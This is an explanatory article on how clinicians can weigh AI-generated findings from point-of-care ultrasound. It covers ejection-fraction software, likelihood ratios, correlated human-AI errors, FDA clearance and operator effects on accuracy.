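# AI interpretation of point-of-care ultrasound: how clinicians should weigh automated findings

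## What the software does during a bedside scan

In point-of-care ultrasound, the treating clinician takes and reads the images at the bedside to answer a specific question, while also looking after the patient. In a hospital imaging department, a sonographer usually takes the images and a specialist reads them later. The probe sends pulses of sound into the body, and the machine builds a moving grey picture from the echoes. Bedside clinicians often use a handheld probe that shows this picture on a phone or tablet.

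Many point-of-care ultrasound devices now run neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of labelled scans how to turn an image into a label or a number. An automated finding is any label, measurement, score or diagnosis that such software produces from the scan. How much weight a clinician can give a finding depends first on which part of the examination the software performed and what it leaves on the screen to check.

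### Who scans, and why the operator matters

Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, describe users in several specialties. Emergency physicians scan injured patients for internal bleeding and look for the cause of shock. Intensive-care doctors use ultrasound to predict whether a patient will respond to fluid, anaesthetists to find nerves and blood vessels, and family doctors to screen the abdomen or the thyroid. They ask narrow questions, such as whether the heart is pumping weakly, how many weeks along a pregnancy is, whether the lung shows B-lines (bright vertical streaks that suggest fluid or other disease in the lung tissue), and whether there is a clot in a leg vein. To check for a clot, the clinician presses on the vein with the probe, which flattens the vein unless it is clotted.

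According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Point-of-Care Echocardiography* (East, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a focused scan of the heart can give a reasonable idea of chamber size, pumping function and fluid around the heart. It is weaker at assessing valve disease and high pressure in the lung arteries, and it does not replace a full echocardiogram.

Ultrasound results depend heavily on the person holding the probe, more than those of any other cross-sectional imaging method, according to Elnaeem (2026) in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. An ultrasound image usually shows one thin slice of the body, so a small tilt of the probe can make the heart look shorter than it is or leave out a valve altogether. Training has not kept up with the spread of the devices. East and colleagues cite a survey of hospitals in which only a fraction of the clinicians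 who used bedside ultrasound felt confident taking and interpreting the images. Manufacturers aim their software at this gap in training, but Kumar and Blaivas point out that the people who receive the output may lack the experience to disagree with it, and that usually no second reader looks at the scan before someone acts on it.

### One scan, from probe to decision

A 70-year-old man arrives in an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure or any of several lung diseases could be the cause. The physician decides to check whether the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, is contracting weakly and whether there is fluid in the lungs.

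The physician selects the cardiac setting, puts gel on the chest and places the probe. Acquisition guidance software can then show the user how to move the probe and when the view is good enough. Caption Guidance, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2020, displays these instructions with a live image-quality meter and automatically records a clip when the image reaches diagnostic quality. In a similar system that East and colleagues illustrate, the meter turns from white to yellow to green, and the user records the clip by hand at green. Nurses new to ultrasound have obtained usable heart images with such help. Elnaeem cautions, however, that a good rating does not make a view adequate for every diagnostic question.

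Once the user has recorded a clip, a network can recognise which view it shows. Cardiologists work with standard views, such as the apical four-chamber view, taken from near the tip of the heart, and the parasternal long-axis view, taken from beside the breastbone. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes a product, AutoEF, that sorts clips into three such views, scores their quality, picks the best ones and alerts the user if none is good enough. Most users will never see this step, but it matters because a measurement made on the wrong view can look normal.

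The software may then label the anatomy so that the physician can see which dark space is the left ventricle. It may also measure the ventricle or classify the scan, for example as "reduced function". When the physician moves the probe to the lungs, another network may count or score the B-lines.

Finally, some products now select images, annotate them and draft the report. This helps because bedside scans often go undocumented. Kumar and Blaivas recount a study in a British emergency department in which 15 of 173 resuscitation patients had any documentation of a bedside scan. But automated reporting also means that a number the physician only glanced at can enter the chart as an established fact. If the number is wrong, many departments may not catch the error later, since GE HealthCare cites a national survey in which just over half of US emergency departments had a workflow with both image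 storage and physician review.

The decision itself stays with the physician, who combines the scan with the history, the examination and the blood tests before choosing a treatment.

### From moving pictures to an ejection fraction

Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood in the left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat. It is the most common number in this field and a good example of how a network turns ultrasound frames into a measurement.

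In the version that follows the cardiologist's own method, a segmentation network marks every pixel that belongs to the inside of the ventricle, frame by frame. The marked area grows and shrinks as the heart beats. The software takes the frame with the largest area as the moment when the ventricle is full (end-diastole) and the one with the smallest as the moment when it is emptiest (end-systole). It then has to estimate a volume from a flat outline. The standard way is to treat the ventricle as a stack of thin discs and add them up. With two views at right angles, the volume is

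V = (π/4) × (L/n) × Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ)

where L is the length of the ventricle, n is the number of discs, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the widths of disc i in the two views. Doing this for both frames gives the end-diastolic volume (EDV) and the end-systolic volume (ESV), and

EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV.

Suppose the man's ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 72 ml after it contracts. Each beat pumps out 48 ml, so the ejection fraction is 48/120, or 40%.

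A small mistake in the outline has a large effect because volume grows with the cube of length. An outline about 3% too big in every direction adds roughly 10% to the volume. If that happens only in the emptiest frame, ESV rises from 72 to about 79 ml and the ejection fraction falls to 34%. The opposite mistake gives 46%. If the outline is too large by the same proportion in both frames, the error cancels. These mistakes matter in practice because they can move a result across the 40% threshold. Clarius (2026), a maker of handheld scanners, gives a drop below 40% as a sign of possible heart failure in describing its own ejection-fraction tool.

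Two tests show roughly how large the errors are. EchoNet-Dynamic, a research model developed using more than 10,000 heart videos, missed the reference value by an average of 4.1 percentage points on data from the original source and 6.0 points on outside data, Kumar and Blaivas report. AutoEF was tested on 186 stored studies from three US hospitals against expert cardiologists' disc calculations. The FDA gives a root mean square deviation of 7.21 points, a measure of typical error that counts large misses more heavily. If the errors follow a bell curve centred near zero, roughly a third of the estimates were more than 7 points from the expert's value. The images in the AutoEF test came from full-size and laptop-sized scanners rather than handheld probes.

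### Four kinds of output

When the screen shows a measurement with the outline or calipers that produced it, the clinician can see whether the line follows the wall of the ventricle and whether the software chose the right frames. Elnaeem recommends checking every automated measurement this way, and measuring again by hand where the placement is doubtful, because a wrong number tends to look plausible.

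Some software labels the anatomy in colour. Clarius (2026) sells a teaching mode, T-Mode Heart, that shows the plain grey scan beside a colour-coded, labelled picture of the same heart. ScanNav Anatomy, which is for anaesthetists, overlays colour on the structures around a nerve. Users compare the labels with the grey scan, which works well for people who already know the anatomy but much less well for beginners.

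Some software gives a **yes/no or graded finding**, such as AutoAS, which GE HealthCare sells for its Vscan Air handheld. AutoAS uses at least two standard views to estimate whether the patient has moderate-to-severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and adds a confidence score. The clinician can look at the same clips and form an opinion, but because a yes or no is a conclusion about the whole picture, there is no line on the screen whose placement they can check.

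According to the FDA (2026), the Butterfly Gestational Age Tool estimates how far along a pregnancy is from a set of sweeps across the abdomen, which the user performs by following animations instead of the live picture. The user has no measurement of the fetus to compare with the estimate.

The same quantity can fall into different groups depending on the product. AutoEF displays the ejection fraction, a margin such as ±6%, a category such as "Normal" with its likelihood, and the clips behind the estimate. The FDA's list of outputs does not include a tracing. A physician can watch the clips, judge by eye whether the heart is contracting well, and edit or reject the estimate, but cannot check an outline for errors. The margin also needs careful interpretation because the software derives it from image quality. On that description, a sharp image of a very unusual heart would still get a narrow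 margin.

### How researchers describe accuracy

Every accuracy figure comes from comparing the software's readings with a reference standard, the best available answer, such as a biopsy result or the judgment of an expert panel. For AutoEF, the standard was measurements by expert cardiologists, so the test shows how closely the software agrees with cardiologists, whose measurements may be wrong.

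Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Suppose 100 patients have weak hearts by the reference standard and 100 do not. Software that flags 90 of the first group and clears 80 of the second has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Together, these give the likelihood ratio, the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease.

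Most software computes a score and flags everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well the score separates diseased from healthy cases across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

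An algorithm and a clinician can have the same AUC but make different mistakes. Kumar and Blaivas describe a study of 649 thyroid nodules, done in radiology rather than at the bedside, in which an algorithm and the radiologists both had an AUC of 0.70. The algorithm was more specific but less sensitive than the radiologists. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.76 and cut recommendations for needle biopsy by 17% without reducing sensitivity.

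In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same images with and without AI output. Elnaeem discusses one from breast ultrasound, again outside the bedside, in which 15 physicians read 900 lesions with established diagnoses. With the software, their average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87 and agreement between readers improved. Elnaeem considers the gain modest and notes that the physicians read without the live examination or the clinical context. This is a serious gap for bedside use, because the bedside reader also acquires the images, and a study of stored images doesn't test that work.

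### What clearance means, and what is on sale in late 2026

Clearance is permission from the FDA to market a device for a stated use. Most AI ultrasound products get it through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Butterfly, for instance, compared its pregnancy tool with the manual calculation on its earlier scanner and with another company's automated fetal measurements. Fewer products, including Caption Guidance, go through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device. Neither route requires proof that patients do better when clinicians use the software.

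The stated use can be narrower than a user would guess. For example, the FDA cleared the pregnancy tool on the condition that its estimate not be used for prenatal management or delivery planning. The software may also change after clearance. If the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can retrain a network or add new views within agreed limits without a new application. Two clinicians using the same product a year apart may therefore be using different versions.

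Elnaeem notes that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which covers all of medicine, had passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025. In handheld ultrasound, Clarius (2026) announced in October that its app includes 30 AI models, and Imaging Technology News' *Clarius App Includes 30 Specialized Ultrasound AI Models* (2026) puts the company's count in December 2025 at 16. Twelve of the 30 automate steps in measurement, and 14 overlay labels and illustrations on the anatomy. The number of models does not show how accurate any of them is.

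GE HealthCare offers heart and lung guidance, B-line scoring, automated ejection fraction and the aortic stenosis estimate on a single handheld device. UltraSight sells probe guidance that works on handheld, laptop and cart-based scanners and leaves the final reading to a physician (UltraSight, 2026). Butterfly has separate modules for B-lines and bladder volume, and Exo, another handheld maker, had 14 AI applications by June 2025, according to Kumar and Blaivas. Outside the bedside, some software already writes the report as well. *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026) describes a cleared breast ultrasound product that finds and characterises lesions and writes them up.

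Companies advertise these tools in stronger terms than their regulatory documents support. Clarius says its ejection-fraction tool "removes this guesswork" and works without user intervention. The FDA (2026) cleared the tool in March, but the regulatory summary, reproduced on the Innolitics website, describes it as assistive and leaves the clinician with ultimate responsibility for the measurement. GE HealthCare recommends AutoAS for early assessment when a formal echocardiogram may be delayed, but adds in a footnote that a comprehensive echocardiogram should inform the final decision.

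## What an automated finding is worth as evidence

Suppose the software on a physician's handheld ultrasound flags a breathless man's left ventricle as weak. Like a blood test result, the flag should shift the probability of a weak heart that the physician held before seeing it (the prior). That prior would be high if the man had a previous heart attack and swollen ankles, and lower if forty years of smoking and a wheeze pointed to his lungs instead. The size of the shift depends on the software's error rates, but the final probability depends just as much on the prior.

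### How far a result moves a probability

A likelihood ratio combines the two error rates in one number. For a positive result it is

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

where 1 − specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the software flags wrongly. For a negative result it is

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity,

where 1 − sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom it misses. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability where it was.

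Hypothetical software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% has a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 0.90/0.15, or 6, and a negative likelihood ratio (LR−) of 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12. To update the odds of a condition after a result, clinicians multiply them by the matching ratio. Odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19.

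If the physician put the probability of a weak heart at 50% before seeing the result, a positive result turns odds of 1 to 1 into 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. With a prior of 5%, the same result turns odds of 1 to 19 into 6 to 19, a probability of about 24%. Of 1,000 people with a 5% prior, 50 have a weak heart, and the software flags 45 of them. It also flags 15% of the 950 without one, or about 143 people. About three in four flags are therefore false alarms, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

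A negative result lowers the probability from 50% to about 11% in the first patient and from 5% to about 0.6% in the second. The second patient's result is reassuring enough for most purposes, but a physician who strongly suspected heart failure in the first still has reason to order a full echocardiogram. A negative result also applies only to what the software assesses, so a normal ejection fraction does not rule out valve disease.

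The prior in a real clinic can be close to the low prior discussed above. In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025), 867 people in Glasgow whose family doctors suspected heart failure had a handheld scan and then a full-size one. Commercial software estimated the ejection fraction from the handheld images. About 6% of the patients had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The software's sensitivity was 61% and its specificity 95%, so its LR+ was about 12, twice that of the invented example. Even so, half of its positive results were wrong, and Campbell and colleagues advise confirming them with a full-size scan.

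They also report an overall accuracy of 93%, find that 97% of negative results were correct, and conclude that the software could exclude weak hearts efficiently. Both figures are high largely because the condition was rare. A program that called every heart normal would have been right in about 94% of these patients. The LR− was about 0.41, so a negative result roughly halved an already small risk.

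### Thirty novices in intensive care

The same kind of negative result leaves far more doubt in intensive care, because weak hearts are much more common there. Gallant, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, gave two hours of instruction, including an hour of practice, to 30 novices, most of whom had never held an ultrasound probe. The novices then scanned intensive-care patients with the Exo Iris, a handheld probe whose software guides the user and estimates the ejection fraction. They obtained usable images in about 96% of scans, with spoken help from an expert if they had not succeeded within five minutes.

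The 30 novices scanned only ten patients between them, two of whom had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The accuracy figures come from 65 other patients, whom a sonographer with 26 years of experience scanned alone. The reference standard was a conventional echocardiogram with a contrast agent, which makes the edge of the ventricle easier to see. By that standard, 27 of the 65 had a reduced ejection fraction.

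From the parasternal long-axis view, the software detected 15 of the 27 patients with a weak heart (a sensitivity of 56%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 38 (a specificity of 90%). From the apical four-chamber view, the sensitivity was the same but the specificity fell to 76%. A positive long-axis result thus raised the probability of a weak heart from 42% to 79%. The paper gives 63%, which matches its counts for the apical view. After a negative long-axis result, the probability was still 26%, since 12 of the 46 patients with negative results had a weak heart.

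Gallant and colleagues conclude that the tool can help confirm a suspected weak heart but cannot confidently exclude one. Their data support this, but with only 27 patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%. The software also displays a range around its estimate. When they took the more cautious approach of using the lower end of that range, averaged over both views, sensitivity rose to 70% and specificity was 82%. A physician who read the output this way would miss fewer weak hearts but would have less reason to trust each flag.

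The figures are less certain to apply to novices. Gallant and colleagues expect them to, because the software gave similar estimates whoever held the probe, but this is an extrapolation, since only two of the novices' patients had weak hearts.

Other studies have reported better results. *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* (Shittu and Quaye, 2025) reviewed nine prospective studies, including a multicentre study with 424 analysed patients and a study of 100 patients in a nurse-led heart-failure clinic. The table gives likelihood ratios calculated from the published percentages.

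| Study and setting | Cut-off for ejection fraction | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallant and colleagues, intensive care, long-axis view | 40% or less | 56% | 90% | 5.6 | 0.49 |
| Gallant and colleagues, intensive care, apical view | 40% or less | 56% | 76% | 2.3 | 0.58 |
| Campbell and colleagues, suspected heart failure | 40% or less | 61% | 95% | 12 | 0.41 |
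| Multicentre study in Shittu and Quaye | below 50% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 12 | 0.08 |
| Nurse-led clinic in Shittu and Quaye | below 50% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 9.8 | 0.17 |

Across the rows, the strength of a "normal" output as evidence varies more than that of an abnormal one, though the rows do not rank the software because the products, cut-offs and patients all differ. Based on the multicentre study, a clinician would take a normal result as strong evidence against a weak heart. The same result should barely change their mind in intensive care, where many patients cannot turn on their side and ventilators and dressings get in the way.

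### When the software and the clinician agree

Physicians usually see the clip as well as the output. Suppose the physician in this example watches it and also thinks the heart looks weak. If the physician's own readings have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, their LR+ is 4. This can be multiplied by the output's LR+ of 6 only if the physician's errors are independent of the software's. In that case, a prior of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, becomes odds of 24 to 19, or about 56%.

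The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the software is wrong. If the clinician saw "reduced function" on the screen and adopted it, there is still only one piece of evidence, and the probability stays near 24%. It therefore matters whether the clinician formed a view before seeing the output.

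A clinician who forms a view separately can still share the software's mistakes, because both depend on the same image. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 healthy patients the image is so poor that both wrongly report disease. The software's other 5 false alarms and the clinician's other 10 fall at random among the remaining 90 patients. Both are then wrong in nearly 11 of the 100, compared with 3 if their errors were independent. If both still correctly detect disease in 72 of every 100 diseased patients, their joint positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 7 instead of 24, and raises the 5% prior to only 26%. The clinician's reading therefore adds almost nothing, even though it was made separately.

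The intensive-care study contains a small example of this. When Gallant and colleagues counted a heart as weak only if the software flagged it in both views, specificity rose to 95% and sensitivity fell to 41%, giving an LR+ of about 8. If errors in the two views had been independent, the LR+ would have been about 13. The size of this gap is uncertain because the comparison is based on only two false positives. The study also found that expert and novice scans tended to produce similar estimates even where both differed from the reference standard. Getting the same number from a repeat scan shows that the software is consistent, but both results could still be wrong.

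Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They measure overlap as the fraction of the software's information that is redundant given what the human already knows. A decision-maker who allows for the overlap never does worse, on average, with the software's advice than without it. One who treats the advice as independent counts the shared evidence twice, and can do worse even when the advice is informative. In the model, this harm occurs when overlap is moderate and the software is weak, but stronger software can make up for the double counting. When overlap is high, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the human or the software should decide alone.

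Evidence that professionals make this mistake comes from radiology, outside the bedside. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's predictions. The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of them, yet on average its help did not improve their diagnoses. To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists' stated probabilities with a formula that can be written in simplified form as

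log(final odds) = b × log(LR of the software) + d × log(odds from own reading).

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives the software's finding and their own reading a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen. The radiologists gave the software too little weight relative to their own reading (b < d) and treated the two as independent. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the software would still help if too little weight were the only error. Ignoring the dependence can make it harmful, and in the experiment diagnoses got worse when the algorithm was uncertain.

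Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, improved their diagnoses. Bedside clinicians have more of this kind of information than almost any other reader of images. For the breathless man, his history, his neck veins and a blood test for heart strain are better candidates for a second piece of evidence than another look at the clip the software has just analysed. Agreement between two sources is strong evidence if they draw on different information. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that a doctor treats only above a certain probability, which neither source can reach alone. In the worked example with independent errors, the clinician's reading alone would raise the 5% prior to 17% and the software's alone would raise it to 24%, but together they raise it above 50%.

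If the software flags the heart but the physician's independent reading is normal, the two findings nearly cancel out. Their likelihood ratios, 6 and 0.25, multiply to 1.5, which raises the 5% prior only to about 7%.

### An ejection fraction of 42%

A likelihood ratio for "reduced" or "not reduced" treats every ejection fraction on the same side of the cut-off alike, which loses a lot of information when the number is close to it. With a cut-off of 40%, for example, a handheld reading of 42% counts the same as one of 60%. The 40% cut-off matters because it helps decide treatment. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that full drug treatment can cut deaths by about half in patients who have heart failure with an ejection fraction at or below 40%.

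How far the true value might be from 42% depends on the spread of the software's errors. Studies often report a correlation, which is a poor guide to that spread. *Artificial intelligence-assisted evaluation of cardiac function by oncology staff in chemotherapy patients* reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between handheld and standard measurements, depending on who scanned. A strong correlation shows that the two methods' readings tend to rise and fall together, but they can still differ by many points in a given patient.

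Limits of agreement are more useful. They give the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two methods used on the same patients. *Multicenter validation study for automated left ventricular ejection fraction assessment* (Kagiyama, Abe and colleagues, 2024) compared automated measurements from a Kosmos handheld with an expert's manual measurements from a full-size machine in 182 patients at two Japanese hospitals. The average difference was small, but the limits of agreement were ±15 percentage points.

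On those figures, an automated ejection fraction of 42% could correspond to an expert measurement anywhere from about 27% to 57%. If the differences follow a bell curve, and if every ejection fraction was equally likely beforehand, the expert would place about 40 of every 100 such patients at or below the cut-off. That number would rise to 97 or 98 for an automated reading of 25% and fall to about 10 for a reading of 50%. For a reading of 42%, the chance of a value below the cut-off is lower in a clinic where nearly everyone has a strong heart than on a ward where many patients do not.

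These limits come from favourable conditions. Cardiologists did the scanning, and the study excluded poor images and patients whose heartbeat was irregular during the examination. Some software is also biased in this range. Gallant and colleagues found that the long-axis estimate tended to be higher than the reference when the ejection fraction was between about 40% and 55%. With that software, a reading of 42% gives more reason to suspect a value below the cut-off than the symmetrical calculation suggests.

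A formal echocardiogram reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. When Campbell and colleagues compared two human measurements of the same full-size scans, the measurements differed by 6.5 points on average. The software's handheld estimate differed from the blinded human measurement by 5.2 points. So the physician should read 42% as a value near the 40% cut-off that could be on either side of it. If symptoms and blood tests point to heart failure, an estimate two points above the cut-off is no reason to withhold further assessment. If the physician records the number, the chart should also note that it is an automated estimate.

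### Why validation figures may not hold at the bedside

The calculations so far have taken sensitivity, specificity and limits of agreement as given. These figures describe a particular group of patients, scanned by particular people on a particular machine.

Validation studies often include a much higher proportion of diseased patients than a clinician will see. In the Japanese study, 85 of the 182 patients had an ejection fraction below 50%. This gives researchers enough diseased patients for a useful estimate, but a smaller share of positive results will be correct where disease is rarer. Likelihood ratios should stay the same if the sick and the healthy patients are of the same kind in both places, but often they are not. Any software will look good in a study that compares obviously failing hearts with obviously normal ones, while a patient who needs a bedside scan may well have borderline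 heart function and damaged lungs.

Unusual patients can also cause errors. The Kosmos software underestimated the volume of the full ventricle by 42 ml on average, with the largest errors in large hearts. Errors in ejection fraction were much smaller, probably because the errors in the full and empty volumes partly cancelled. A later version, trained on more patients with enlarged hearts, reduced the problem. Kumar and Blaivas list heavy patients and children among the groups that are scarce in the field's training data. They also report that models trained on one manufacturer's full-size machines often lose several percentage points of AUC on handhelds or on another maker's images, because each device processes the echoes differently.

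Published figures can also leave out the patients who were hardest to scan. The Glasgow study did not exclude anyone beforehand for poor image quality, but the software produced an ejection fraction for 61% of the handheld scans, and the main comparison covered only 445 of the 867 patients. The sensitivity of 61% applies only to patients with a result, so it does not measure the share of all weak hearts that the pathway would find. Accredited staff did all the scanning, and less experienced users would probably get fewer results.

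The reference standard in this field is usually an expert's opinion. Kagiyama and colleagues note that ejection fractions from two-dimensional ultrasound vary between readers and differ from those measured by magnetic resonance imaging, so a better reference might move some patients across the diagnostic cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the opinions of five chest radiologists and called the result a "diagnostic standard" to distinguish it from the truth. They argue that many chest conditions have no definitive test, and that doctors order such tests selectively where they exist. This is reasonable, but relying on expert opinion can bias accuracy figures in either direction. The software looks worse than it is if its mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, and better if it makes the same mistakes, perhaps because it learned from similar experts.

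Clinicians may not be able to check these points. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices of all kinds that the FDA cleared up to 2023. Sample size was available for 47% of them, and patient demographics for fewer than 5%.

### From accurate findings to better outcomes

Even an accurate finding helps a patient only if it changes what the clinician does for the better. Manufacturers have seldom tested this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device in the FDA's database up to December 2025, across all of medicine. They searched the FDA's public summaries for links to registered trials, then looked for results and publications.

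Researchers found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices and published, peer-reviewed results for 12. Only 3 had been tested in a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness, ability to function or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for these outcomes. None of the 22 devices in anaesthesiology had a registered trial.

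The count probably misses some evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every FDA summary, did not search systematically for unregistered studies and had no access to manufacturers' internal work. They also did not compare AI devices with other medical devices, for which outcome trials may be scarce too. The 3 devices counted had been evaluated in this way, but that does not mean they helped patients or that the other 1,354 do not.

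The gap between accuracy and patient benefit matters more for some findings than for others. Heart failure with a low ejection fraction has effective treatments, so an accurate flag that leads to a confirmed diagnosis can clearly help the patient. A finding of uncertain importance in a patient without symptoms has no such clear benefit, and acting on it may lead only to more tests. The clinician then needs separate evidence that treating the condition helps, because neither regulatory clearance nor a high AUC shows that it does.

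### Doing this while scanning

Clinicians scanning an unstable patient won't convert probabilities to odds, and the usual view is that they don't need to. A common convention in evidence-based medicine treats a likelihood ratio above about 10 as strong evidence, 5 to 10 as moderate and 2 to 5 as weak. For negative results, the matching boundaries are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Someone in the department can work out the category once for each product and question, using the study that best matches the local patients. The clinician then needs only a rough prior estimate of whether the diagnosis is unlikely, possible or as likely as not.

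| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | From a 5% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for disease | 10 | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| Moderate, for disease | 5 | 21% | 56% | 83% |
| Weak, for disease | 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| Weak, against disease | 0.5 | 3% | 11% | 33% |
| Moderate, against disease | 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Strong, against disease | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |

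The categories are coarse, but they keep the distinctions that change decisions. They fit the intensive-care study's conclusion well, since a low ejection fraction from the long-axis view is moderate evidence of a weak heart and a normal one is weak evidence against it. A physician who remembers only that will correctly order a full echocardiogram for a patient in shock whose automated reading is normal, without doing any arithmetic. The table also shows that a disease that was unlikely before the scan remains unlikely even after strong evidence for it, with a probability of about one in three.

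The radiology experiment gives some reason for caution about this reply. The radiologists had no explicit time limit, had studied 50 example cases with the algorithm's output and had passed a comprehension test. They answered on a slider with verbal labels from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", yet they still misjudged how much the algorithm's prediction added to what they had seen. Lack of time for calculation does not explain this error, and rough categories alone will not prevent it, since a clinician can double-count two "moderate" results as easily as two numbers. The categories therefore need a rule. When the clinician and the software agree about the same images, the evidence stays in the category of the stronger reading, and it moves up only when something other than those images supports the finding. This rule will sometimes undervalue a skilled clinician's separate reading.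 When the prior probability is low, that mistake usually leads to a confirmatory scan, whereas counting one misleading picture twice can lead to unnecessary treatment.

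## Whether the scan was good enough for the software

A likelihood ratio from a validation study applies only to scans like the ones in that study. A laboratory can standardise a blood sample before analysing it, but ultrasound software has to work with whichever slice of the body the clinician captures by hand. The same program can therefore be right about a patient when one person does the scan and wrong when another does.

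### How the operator changes the picture

In the apical four-chamber view, the slice should pass through the true tip of the left ventricle. If the probe sits too high on the chest or tilts the wrong way, the slice cuts through the side wall instead and the ventricle looks short and round, which cardiologists call foreshortening. The disc formula multiplies by the ventricle's length, so a ventricle that looks 10% too short gives a volume about 10% too small, even if its widths are right. As with a badly drawn outline, the error cancels out of the ejection fraction if both frames lose the same proportion. But the heart moves and twists as it beats, so the loss can differ between frames. If foreshortening removes 10% from the second volume only, a true ejection fraction of 40% becomes 46%. The slice may also miss the tip, where some heart attacks do their damage.

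Pressure from the probe changes the shape of soft tissue. Doctors treat a thyroid nodule that is taller than it is wide as more suspicious for cancer. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) describes one such nodule that experts measured at 30 mm high and 29 mm wide. Pressing hard enough to flatten it by 2 mm would have removed that warning sign. In a leg-vein scan, pressing too lightly leaves a healthy vein open, which makes it look as if it contains a clot.

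Gain is how much the machine amplifies the returning echoes. Too much gain fills the dark inside of the ventricle with grey speckle and blurs the edge that a segmentation network has to trace, while too little makes parts of the wall disappear. Gain also changes how dark a thyroid nodule looks, which is one of the features doctors use to judge the risk of cancer. The depth setting determines how far into the body the picture reaches. If it is too deep, the heart fills only a small part of the frame and the network has few pixels to work with, and if it is too shallow, the far side of the heart is off the screen.

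Some software also needs the user to mark where to look. S-Detect for Thyroid, a Samsung program, analyses a region that the user selects on one frozen image. If the region includes a neighbouring blood vessel or cuts off the edge of the nodule, the software may outline and measure the wrong thing.

How much each of these factors contributes is uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Li and Wang (2026) list compression, probe frequency and region selection among the factors that can change an image's texture. Discussing models that predict gene mutations from thyroid scans, they describe these factors as plausible but unproven explanations for the differences between studies. Reader studies cannot show how much each factor contributes, because every reader sees the same stored images.

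### Twenty operators and the same five patients

Edström and colleagues measured the operator's effect directly at a hospital in Copenhagen. Ear, nose and throat doctors in Denmark do their own neck scans instead of sending patients to radiology, so the setting is close to point-of-care ultrasound. The 20 operators were eight final-year medical students, three junior trainees and nine senior trainees, each of whom had done at least 100 neck scans. Five patients with thyroid nodules each lay at a separate station with its own Samsung machine. Every operator scanned every patient and had ten minutes at each station.

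The operator graded the nodule on a European scale of cancer risk. They then froze the cross-sectional image they thought showed it best and ran S-Detect, which labelled the nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". After seeing the label, they graded the nodule again. The researchers used each grade and the nodule's size to determine whether it needed a needle biopsy, and compared that decision with the consensus of three experts. They judged the software's labels against laboratory examination of the nodule's cells or tissue.

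The software was right in 71.3% of cases on average, but its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Accuracy averaged 74.4% for the students, 60% for the junior trainees and 72.2% for the senior trainees, differences that chance could explain. The results varied far more from one nodule to another.

| Laboratory diagnosis | Did the experts advise a biopsy? | Scans the software labelled correctly |
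|---|---|---|
| Papillary thyroid cancer | Yes | 15% |
| Benign goitre, partly fluid | Yes | 90% |
| Benign cyst | No | 100% |
| Benign follicular adenoma | Yes | 100% |
| Benign goitre, solid | Yes | 55% |

Operators' scores ranged from 40% to 100%, but with five patients each, that is a range of only two to five correct labels. Given the rates in the table, equally skilled operators would produce about the same range by chance. Of every 20 operators, on average, about one would get two correct labels and one or two would get all five. The trial therefore shows that the software's answer depends on the picture a person happens to choose, but not that some people reliably choose better pictures.

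Edström and colleagues think the choice of image plane is the most likely explanation, since S-Detect analyzes a single plane, and two planes through the same nodule can look quite different. They cite studies of the company's breast software in which the diagnosis changed between two planes in 12% to 18% of cases. Their own trial could not separate the effect of the plane from the effects of pressure, gain or region.

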